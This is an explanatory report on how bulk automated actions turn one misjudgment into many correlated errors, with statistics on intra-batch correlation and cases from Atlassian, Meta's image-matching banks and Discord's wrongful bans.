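# How bulk actions turn a single model misjudgment into many correlated errors

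## What is a bulk action, and how does one judgment reach many items?

A bulk action is an action that an organisation takes on many items at once, based on a single judgment. For example, a social network might delete every copy of an image, or a welfare agency might stop payments to everyone whose records meet some condition. The judgment may come from a machine-learning model, a fixed rule or a person. If it is wrong, it is often wrong for many of the items at once. In *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that because automation handles high volumes quickly, one error in a system's design or operation could produce "a very large number of incorrect or invalid decisions".

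### The basic terms

Suppose a platform's moderators find that a web address leads to a scam page, and an engineer deletes all 4,000 posts that contain the address. Each post is an item, and the 4,000 posts are the batch. The selector, here a text search for the address, determines which items are in the batch. In other cases it may be a rule, a match or a command. The moderators' judgment is that posts with this address are part of a scam, and the search only approximates that judgment. If a consumer group has posted a warning that quotes the address, the search selects the warning too. The warning is then a false positive, an item that the platform acted on and should have left alone.

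False positives are routine on large platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means that eight or nine in every hundred enforcement actions were mistakes. The figure is an estimate from samples labelled by people, and Meta acknowledges that they sometimes err. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on the two platforms in one quarter of 2025. This figure is much smaller because it divides the mistakes by everything people posted rather than by the actions Meta took.

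The unit of action is the smallest thing that the action can apply to. In the scam example it is a post, but if the platform could only suspend accounts, it would be an account, and the consumer group would lose its whole page over one warning. In a real case from November 2026, the unit was an entire Google account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google's anti-hijacking systems suspended a developer's account by mistake. Such a suspension can shut a person out of Gmail, Photos, Drive and every outside service that they sign into with Google. Google said in response that misuse of Gemini, its AI model, or Antigravity, its coding tool, disables only the service in question, a smaller unit than the account, and only after a warning.

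Software engineers borrowed the term "blast radius" from explosives. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud-computing business, defines it as the maximum impact that a system failure might have. For bulk actions, it means how many items one mistake can affect, and how badly it can harm each, before someone stops it. Deleting 4,000 posts and suspending 4,000 accounts affect the same number of items, but the suspensions have the larger blast radius because each one does more harm. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares limiting failures to using bulkheads in a ship, which confine a breach in the hull to one compartment.

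### Why organisations act in bulk

The most obvious reason is volume. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons for their content moderation decisions. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million decisions a day. Of these decisions, 43% were fully automated. Spending one minute on each decision would take about 44,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, so human review would also be expensive. Fake accounts alone are similarly numerous. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion of them on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025.

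Platforms also need to act quickly against coordinated abuse. In April 2026 Google terminated 1,763 YouTube channels that it attributed to a single network linked to China, and in May another 5,090, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). If a reviewer took those channels one at a time, most of the network would keep running in the meantime, and its operators could open new channels as the old ones closed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's move to more advanced automated enforcement, whose aims include responding faster to events and stopping more scams.

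Equal treatment is another reason to automate. Two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer, but human caseworkers often give them different ones. The Ombudsman's guide lists improved consistency as a benefit of automation. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that many people doubt whether algorithms will reduce bias, but they regard greater consistency as "certainly achievable". However, some laws require the decision-maker to weigh a person's circumstances, and under such a law, treating everyone on a list identically can be a mistake.

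### Four routes from one judgment to many items

The most familiar way for one judgment to reach many items is for a system to apply the same rule, threshold or prompt to a whole list. A platform may remove every post to which a model gives a spam score above 0.9, or an office may ask a language model the same question about each of 10,000 grants. One person's choice of threshold or prompt governs the whole list, even though the model produces a new output for each item. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* describes an Australian system that monitors whether jobseekers meet their obligations and that cancelled income support automatically, without considering the person's circumstances. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, which shows that a batch can build up slowly.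 (The nickname refers to an earlier Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts.) The system applied fixed rules and used no learned model.

When a platform matches uploads against stored entries, the batch has no fixed size. Someone judges one image once, and the platform stores a digital fingerprint of it. Software then compares each new upload with the stored fingerprints and removes whatever matches, so the judgment also applies to copies posted later. Facebook repeatedly removed a cartoon about police violence in Colombia because of one wrong entry in its store.

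Action can also spread through links between accounts or records. If a platform bans one account and believes that the same person runs three others, it may ban those too. This is useful against networks like the one on YouTube, where many channels serve one operator, but only if the link is real. In November 2025, a YouTuber known as Enderman lost a second channel because of a supposed link to a channel with three copyright strikes, and then lost the main channel. According to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*, Enderman had no apparent connection to the offending channel, and YouTube later reinstated Enderman. It is unclear how YouTube establishes such links, so the case is not evidence about any particular model.

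Finally, one command with a broad selector can reach a whole batch directly. Atlassian (2022), which makes the project-management tool Jira, described such a case. Its engineers meant to delete an outdated app from customers' sites, but the team that requested the deletion supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of the app's. A script then deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. No model was involved, but an AI agent with permission to delete files can do the same kind of damage with one command.

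These routes can combine. A false match may suspend an account, and the suspension may then spread to every account that shares its phone number.

### Where the mistake can lie

A wrong bulk action can result from a mistake in the judgment, in the data or in the step that turned the judgment into an action. These mistakes look much alike to the person who loses an account or a payment, but anyone trying to prevent the next one needs to know which occurred.

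In the Australian cancellations, the judgment itself was wrong. The system treated a missed obligation as sufficient grounds for cancellation when the law required more, so perfect records would not have helped. In other cases, the rule may be reasonable but the data wrong. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, used data matching, with no learned model, to find families who had emigrated and stop their Child Benefit payments. Stopping the benefit for people who have left the country is sensible, but the travel records missed some return journeys, so payments were stopped for families who had only been away.

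Atlassian's mistake lay in the action step. The company was right that the app was redundant, and the script had worked on an earlier run against 30 sites, where it was given the correct numbers and removed only the app. The handover between two teams failed, and none of the safeguards around the script caught the error. Reviewers checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the numbers referred to. The interface accepted numbers for both apps and sites, and deleted whichever it received without warning which it was. A trial in the test environment could not have exposed the problem because the numbers did not exist there.

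The Ombudsman's guide deals with these weaknesses separately. It asks agencies to check their rules against the legislation and to let people dispute third-party data. It also notes that publishing a rule does not show whether the code implements it correctly. A more accurate model improves only the judgment, so it would not have helped the British families or Atlassian's customers.

### How far one mistake can reach

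A simple product gives the size of the damage:

harm = items reached per hour × hours until the halt × harm per item

In an invented example, an online marketplace introduces a fraud rule that wrongly suspends 200 honest sellers an hour. Someone halts the rule after six hours, and each seller loses £50 in sales before the marketplace restores the account. The total loss is 200 × 6 × £50, or £60,000. If someone had halted the rule after one hour, the loss would have been £10,000. If the rule had hidden one listing per seller instead of suspending accounts, and each seller had lost £5, the loss after six hours would have been £6,000. Because the factors multiply, dividing any one of them by ten divides the total by ten.

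According to Atlassian's timeline, the script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 and deleted 883 sites, about 2,300 an hour, stopping only because it reached the end of its list. A customer filed the first support ticket at 07:46, but the company's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. Staff did not confirm that the script was the cause until 08:53. By then, a script with a longer list would have deleted about 2,900 sites at the same rate. The batch size therefore caps the number of errors the first two factors can produce, and in this case nothing else limited it.

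The third factor, harm per item, is harder to estimate. Atlassian's customers lost at most five minutes of data, but some went without their products for up to 14 days, so most of the harm built up after the script had finished. The harm was also uneven, because many of the deleted sites were inactive, free or small. An average harm per item is good enough for planning, but it can hide a few very bad outcomes.

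A slow mistake can reach as many items as a fast one. The Australian system cancelled 964 people's payments over more than two years, about as many as the sites Atlassian lost in 23 minutes. The bug that may have led to around 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform Discord had also been active since May 2026 when Washenko (2026) reported it in July, in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*.

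### A thousand caseworkers and one rule

Bulk decisions can be as accurate on average as individual ones. If 1,000 caseworkers decide one case each, and each has an independent 2% chance of error, they will make about 20 mistakes in total, and nearly always between 10 and 30. The mistakes will have little in common. One caseworker might have misread a date, and another might have been tired.

If one rule decides all 1,000 cases, it may also make 20 mistakes, but they could all be in the cases of the 20 claimants who are paid weekly, because the rule assumes monthly pay. Or the rule may be right for the whole batch 98 times in 100 and wrong for the whole batch the other two times. It still averages 20 mistakes per batch, but each batch contains either none or 1,000. An average error rate does not distinguish these situations. Meta described its mistake rate in the last quarter of 2025 as steady,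 except for a "very brief period" in which a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. A single figure for the whole quarter would hide most of that increase.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, since caseworkers who follow the same faulty manual will share its errors. A related problem is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker alone. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), one consequence is that every firm may reject the same applicant, so applying elsewhere offers less protection than it seems to. In a bulk action, the correlated errors instead affect many people who deal with the same organisation.

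Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the danger. They point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants goes without work whether or not firms share an algorithm, and only the people differ. This argument does not apply to most bulk actions. A platform, for example, has no quota of accounts to suspend, so a bad rule can increase the number of suspensions as well as change who is suspended. They also argue that faults may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on a single algorithm, which applies better to bulk actions. To find the caseworkers' 20 mistakes, someone would have to reopen all 1,000 files. With the rule, one complaint from a claimant on weekly pay can lead the agency to the other 19 mistakes, provided it recorded which cases the rule decided and why.

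## Why are the errors correlated, and what does that do to the damage?

Errors in a batch are correlated when they share a cause. The 20 claimants on weekly pay all lost out because of one assumption in the rule. A gap in a shared database or a fault in the script that carries out the action can have the same effect. Errors can also be correlated when a model judges each item separately, because it is likely to misjudge similar items in the same way.

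*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this effect in GRPO, a method of training language models in which the model writes several answers to one question and an automatic checker marks each of them. With eight answers per question, the correlation between the checker's errors was 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the checker errs on all eight answers or on none. The correlation was near zero when the checker only had to ignore formatting, such as a percent sign, but between 0.38 and 0.69 when it had to work out the structure of an answer, such as a fraction or an interval. A checker that cannot read one way of writing a fraction will presumably reject every correct answer in that form. The items in most bulk actions are more varied than eight answers to one question, so the errors are probably less correlated, but even a much lower correlation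 has a large effect in a large batch.

### The number of errors in a batch

If a batch has n items and the action has probability p of being wrong for each one, the expected number of errors is np, whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlation changes the variance, which measures how much the number of errors varies from batch to batch. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in errors.

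To find the variance, score each item 1 if the action is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single score has a variance of p(1−p), so the n items contribute np(1−p). If the errors are correlated, each pair of items adds a further term, the covariance. It equals ρp(1−p), where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the intra-batch correlation, meaning the correlation between the scores of two items in the same batch. Each of the n items pairs with n−1 others, and the sum counts every pair in both orders, which makes n(n−1) such terms. Adding everything up gives:

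variance = np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p) = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

The formula assumes that every item has the same p and every pair has the same ρ. In a real batch, some pairs are much more alike than others, so ρ is a rough average. Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect and use it when they interview whole households or villages, whose members tend to give similar answers.

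Suppose an agency applies a rule to 10,000 items and the rule is wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the number of errors is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 196, and the standard deviation is 14. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9,999 × 0.1, or 1,000.9. This raises the variance to about 196,000 and the standard deviation to about 443.

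| Intra-batch correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Effective number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 14 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 46 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 141 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 443 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,400 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 looks weak when you consider only two items. If one is wrong, the probability that the other is also wrong is p + ρ(1−p), which here is 11.8% instead of 2%, so the other is still probably correct. But the effect on the total is large because 10,000 items form about 50 million pairs.

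For example, a rule would produce these figures if it made no mistakes in about five batches out of six and was wrong for 11.8% of the items in the sixth, which would then contain about 1,180 errors. The range "200 plus or minus 443" is misleading because the number of errors cannot be negative. Correlated errors typically produce many batches with fewer errors than average and a few with far more. A rule that is either right for every item in a batch or wrong for every item has a ρ of 1.

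### The effective number of decisions

The last column of the table comes from dividing n by the bracket:

effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)ρ]

The effective number of decisions in a batch is the number of independent decisions whose error rate would vary as much as the batch's. If the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.1, a batch of 10,000 decisions has an effective number of about ten. A batch of 100,000 would still have an effective number of about ten, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

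If the errors are correlated, a rule's success on 10,000 items is much weaker evidence about the next batch than 10,000 independent successes would be, because the shared cause may be present in that batch. It is also little help in estimating ρ, which is hard to do without seeing several batches. A finished batch can still be checked, even when the effective number is small. By then the shared cause has either occurred or not, so a random sample can estimate that batch's own error rate.

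### When the spread matters

If every error costs the same and the organisation can afford a bad month, the spread makes no difference in the long run. At £50 per error, the errors in a batch cost £10,000 on average for any value of ρ.

The result changes if people have to queue for a remedy. Suppose that everyone who wrongly loses an account appeals, and that staff can resolve 300 appeals a week. With independent errors, each batch leads to about 200 appeals, which staff clear within the week. In the pattern with one bad batch in six, the bad batch leads to 1,180 appeals at once, and the last person waits almost four weeks. If all 10,000 decisions were wrong, clearing the queue would take 33 weeks. In all three cases, the office has enough staff to handle the average number of appeals.

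Total waiting time in such a queue grows with the square of the number of people in it, because each extra person waits behind all the others. The average of that square is the variance of the number plus the square of its mean. This is 196 + 200², or about 40,000, for independent errors and about 236,000 for ρ = 0.1. Total waiting time is therefore almost six times as long at ρ = 0.1, although the average number of errors is the same. At ρ = 1 it is about 50 times as long, assuming each queue clears before the next bad batch.

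Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. If the main harm to a company is a lawsuit or a scandal, and one wrongful suspension is as likely to cause it as a thousand, the company is better off with all the errors in one batch than with a few in every batch.

Correlation also matters because the errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Three companies are hiring from ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, every candidate still gets an offer. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases. Similarly, a benefit claimant with unusual records could lose several payments at once if those records cause errors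 under the rules for each one.

The people who lose out may also belong disproportionately to one group. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models from different providers on hiring decisions across 76 occupations. Each model chose which of two candidates to interview, with names and graduation dates varied to signal race, gender and age. The study compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The systemic exclusion rate, which measures how often candidates are rejected everywhere, was 5.6% for the raw models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. For the post-trained models, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of bias against older applicants. Part of the increase after post-training may be legitimate, since the models also became better at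 recognising suitable candidates, and it is not an error for them all to reject an unsuitable one. Better recognition would not justify the difference between age groups, because the same profiles were given different graduation dates.

### The case for consistent decisions

So far the comparison has held the error rate fixed at 2%. Supporters of uniform rules argue that such rules would lower it, because human decisions vary for no good reason. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, told Frueh (2022) about an experiment in which many underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the difference was closer to 50%. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, where the figure is 55%, Kahneman said that people at the company put the cost of the mistaken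 premiums in the billions of dollars.

In the interview with Frueh, Kahneman said that algorithms give the same answer to the same problem and are easier to improve than people. He added that their biases are easier to see, whereas noise hides the biases of human judges. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, similarly argues that algorithms can counteract cognitive biases in public agencies because they rely on statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts, although they can also reproduce discrimination in their inputs or in the outcome they predict. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary on the book, finds its treatment of AI less careful than the rest. The claim about identical answers, for example, is true of a fixed rule, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

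How much more accurate than caseworkers a rule must be depends on how harm grows with the number of mistakes. Suppose caseworkers make independent errors 5% of the time, and a rule with an intra-batch correlation of 0.1 errs 2% of the time. Over 10,000 cases, the caseworkers make 500 mistakes on average and the rule makes 200, so the rule is better if each mistake does the same harm. If harm grows with the square of the number of mistakes, as waiting time does, the rule's advantage almost disappears, because the average square is about 250,000 for the caseworkers and 236,000 for the rule. The rule would do more of this squared harm than caseworkers who err 4% of the time.

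Real caseworkers would do worse than this because their errors are not fully independent. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with medical-imaging models on the same pictures of skin and found that the dermatologists were more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about a picture.

Uniform rules also make errors easier to correct, because the errors are consistent. One complaint can lead to the other affected cases, as with the claimants on weekly pay, and a single amendment to the rule then prevents the mistake from recurring. Retraining a caseworker who misread a date doesn't fix other caseworkers' mistakes.

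This is a strong argument for processes that run for months, where a correction can still spare most of the people in line, but a much weaker one for fast actions. Atlassian's script finished in 23 minutes, and correcting it afterwards did not restore any sites. Uniformity also removes a warning sign. When two caseworkers decide similar cases differently, at least one of them is probably wrong, and a supervisor who notices can investigate. A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer every time, so only someone who knows the right answers can detect its bias.

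Learned models are also harder to amend than written rules. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and sentiment in text from 2020 to 2022, comparing three competing systems for each task. When a system improved, items that both competitors had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. An Amazon system corrected 303 errors on a set of texts, none of them on a text that both competitors had also misjudged. The developers may not have been trying to fix shared errors, but their general improvements mostly helped people whom another system already judged correctly.

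### Many organisations, one algorithm

Errors can be correlated beyond a single batch when several organisations use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how this monoculture can lower the quality of decisions, using a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both, and the firms then choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next candidate on the same list, whereas an independent ranking would give it a fresh assessment of everyone who is left. They prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm would do best to adopt, even though the two hires together would be better if neither firm adopted it. This is not true of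 every shared algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would still improve the two hires.

The theorem shows that such losses are possible but does not show that they are large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on the loss in a related model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. How large the loss can be in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model remains an open question.

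In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often every model in a group failed the same person, and divided this by the rate that independent failures would produce. A ratio above 1 means that the failures concentrate on the same people. In one set of experiments, they trained separate models to predict outcomes such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some groups, all the models were trained on the same records; in others, each was trained on different records from the same source. The groups with shared records generally had higher ratios, even though both kinds of group had almost identical average error rates. The concentration was much stronger among individuals than among racial groups, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of it.

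Sharing a model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues expected image classifiers built on the same large pretrained model to fail together more often than classifiers trained from scratch, but found the opposite. They suggest that because the pretrained model was trained on a much larger dataset, the classifiers built on it were less likely to pick up the quirks of the smaller one.

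Toups and colleagues found that commercial systems tended to fail on the same inputs, even though competing companies made them. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Some recordings may be harder for any system, and the researchers deliberately did not adjust for that.

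### How similar the errors of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of the agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others.

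They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random, around 20% had none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. When the simulation let firms hire only one person each, the applicants who got jobs were more likely to work for a firm they preferred, because the best-ranked ones had several offers to choose from.

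Two very accurate models agree on most questions just because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore designed a measure of similarity that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that, even by this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

### A second model is a weaker check than its accuracy suggests

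An organisation worried about a bad batch may ask another model to review the decisions before acting on them. If the second model is right 92% of the time, it can be expected to catch 92% of the first model's errors only if the two models' errors are independent.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave language models pairs of responses, asked which was better, and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each 91–93% accurate on one test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

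The earlier formula for a pair of items also works for a pair of models judging one item. If both models have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the probability that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. In a batch of 10,000 decisions, the first model would make about 800 errors. The second model would miss about 480 of them, while an independent reviewer of the same accuracy would miss 64. The second model would still catch 40% of the errors, which may make it worth using, but that is less than half as many as the independent reviewer would catch. The figures come from comparing responses, and the correlation may be higher or lower for spam or benefit claims.

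Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which the formula for the effective number converts to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, so an organisation that acted automatically on every unanimous verdict would make about one mistake in eleven on items like these, although people also disagree on many of them. The corresponding effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, so people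 also share errors, but less.

A majority vote can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an organisation could catch most of the majority's errors by holding back every item on which the models disagree and asking a person to decide. This would also hold back items that the majority got right but a single model got wrong.

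The choice of second model also matters, because independent errors help only if the extra reviewer is accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Mixing the two kinds raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the smaller models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

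Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model helps with reviewing. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that a language model had produced. Two reviews by the same model, in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a strong model from another company raised this to 56.7%. Two reviews by that other model did about as well, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

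Even a quite different type of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model specialised for scoring work against set criteria, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Possible explanations include similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct scores. The data were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

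Changing the model doesn't fix errors in data that both models use. The Child Benefit case involved data matching and no learned model, but a language model reviewing the same travel records would have had no sign that the families had come home. For such errors, the correlation between two reviewers is close to 1, even if one is a person, unless someone consults another source, such as the family.

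## How have platforms removed posts and suspended accounts by the thousand in error?

Several large platforms have removed posts or banned accounts in bulk and later admitted they were wrong. The best documented cases involve image matching, in which software looks for copies of an image that someone has already judged. Companies have disclosed much less about the waves of account bans that users reported in 2025 and 2026, so it is harder to tell whether those bans had a common cause.

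### How image matching works

Software checks each upload against millions of stored images by comparing their hashes, which are short strings of digits, because comparing the images pixel by pixel would be slow. With the strictest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so the software finds only identical files. Anyone can evade it by cropping a picture or saving it at a lower quality.

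Similarity matching can also catch altered copies. One simple method shrinks an image to an eight-by-eight grid of 64 grey squares and averages their brightness. It then records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Saving the image at a lower quality changes few of these digits. To compare two images, the software counts the positions where their digits differ and reports a match if the count is no higher than a threshold, such as ten.

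A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated images. If each digit were as random as a coin toss, two unrelated images would differ at ten or fewer positions about once in 100 million comparisons. But the software compares each upload with every stored image, so with a million stored images, about one upload in 100 would match something by chance. At a threshold of five, this would fall to about one upload in two million, but the software would miss more altered copies.

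Platforms use longer fingerprints than this, which makes random matches much rarer. But real pictures often share patterns. Many landscapes, for example, have a bright sky above dark ground, so their fingerprints agree at many positions. A single stored image that resembles a common type of picture can therefore produce many false matches.

Matching can also spread a mistake even when it works perfectly, if someone adds an image that breaks no rule to the set it matches against. The same can happen with video. YouTube uses technology to remove new uploads of videos it has already judged to break its rules and, where it can, gives each copy the same removal reason as the original.

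### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains why. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

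A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks. Each bank stores fingerprints for a particular policy, and this one was for criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, put a warning screen over them or leave them alone. It can also have the bank check only new uploads or scan everything already on the platform. In this case the software reached an old comment that only three people had viewed and nobody had reported.

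A person made the original mistake, and the software only found copies of the image. The case therefore doesn't show how accurate learned models are, but if a model chose what went into the bank, its mistakes would spread in the same way.

To guard against such mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could be added to a bank of this kind. If Meta followed the rule here, two people made the same error, which is more likely when reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmless images for the bank. Two reviewers would both approve 0.25% of them if their errors were independent, but about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many, if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Both reviewers may have made the error because the cartoon looks like an official emblem combined with a violent scene, which could mislead any reviewer who did not recognise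 it as satire.

Of the users who lost posts to this one entry, 215 appealed and 210 won. Each time, a reviewer decided that the cartoon was acceptable, but it stayed in the bank because the appeals process dealt with individual posts and not with the entry they had all matched. The user whose case reached the Board had lost their appeal to Meta, which upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement, and later accepted that this was also wrong.

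Meta had two alerts active for this bank, one for stored images that went viral and another for those with many successful appeals. Around the time of the removal, the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the image. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for re-reviewing it. Meta then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the strikes and restrictions that had come with the removals. Users who accumulate enough strikes can lose their accounts.

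The Board recommended that Meta reassess stored images when their removal draws many appeals and a large share of those appeals succeed, limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it from the bank, and publish its banks' error rates for each policy.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first recommendation in part, because separate teams run the banks and no single team could apply one solution to all of them. Some teams had an "appeals circuit breaker", and Meta expected more to adopt it. It pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed, so that staff can review the entry again. This would probably have stopped the cartoon's removal long before the 210th successful appeal. The pause also doesn't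 depend on an engineer acting on an alert, which was the weakness the case exposed.

Meta was also testing a tool to find common causes of false positives. When staff find that a stored image is harmless, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies. Like an enforcement bank, this bank reuses a single judgment, so if staff add a harmful image by mistake, all of its copies could stay up.

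On the second recommendation, Meta said that teams for some established banks pull out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible re-review. It promised to work towards time limits for every bank, but not a single limit for all of them. It declined to publish the banks' error rates, arguing that figures for one component could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. A bank's error rate shouldn't be read as the error rate of the whole system, but in the cartoon case the later steps corrected only some of the mistakes and left their source in place. Meta could have seen this from that bank's error rate.

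### Discord's upload pause

In the first days of July 2026, Discord users reported that the platform had banned them for posting pictures of chessboards, game textures and Minecraft's inventory screen, which shows a player's possessions in a grid. One user said Discord had permanently suspended them for alleged child sexual abuse material after they posted a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*).

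Discord explained that it flags images by checking their similarity to known harmful material, a method that can produce false positives. When the software flags an image, it should pause the user's uploads until a staff member reviews the image, then lift the pause if the image is harmless. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) reports that a bug made the software ban the account instead. The bug also stopped the software from lifting the ban automatically, so the ban remained even after staff had cleared the account.

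The reviewers therefore made the right decision, but it had no effect. Discord had a person check each flagged image, the safeguard that critics of automated moderation most often ask for, but the process failed before and after that check. In the earlier formula, the bug mainly increased the harm per item. A false match should have briefly stopped a user from uploading, but some users lost their accounts for weeks.

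Discord gave two slightly different counts of the users it had wrongly banned. Its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, wrote that the bug had banned about 200 users over grid-like images that weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, or about 8,200 in all. The company's support account reported around 8,200 from May until the previous week, plus 200 more at the weekend, or about 8,400 in all. Either the support account added the 200 to a total that already included them, or Vishnevskiy rounded 8,200 down to 8,000, but it is unclear from the two statements which happened. The first post in the support thread, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) reproduces, mentioned only the 200 or so accounts from the weekend, about one in 40 of the total.

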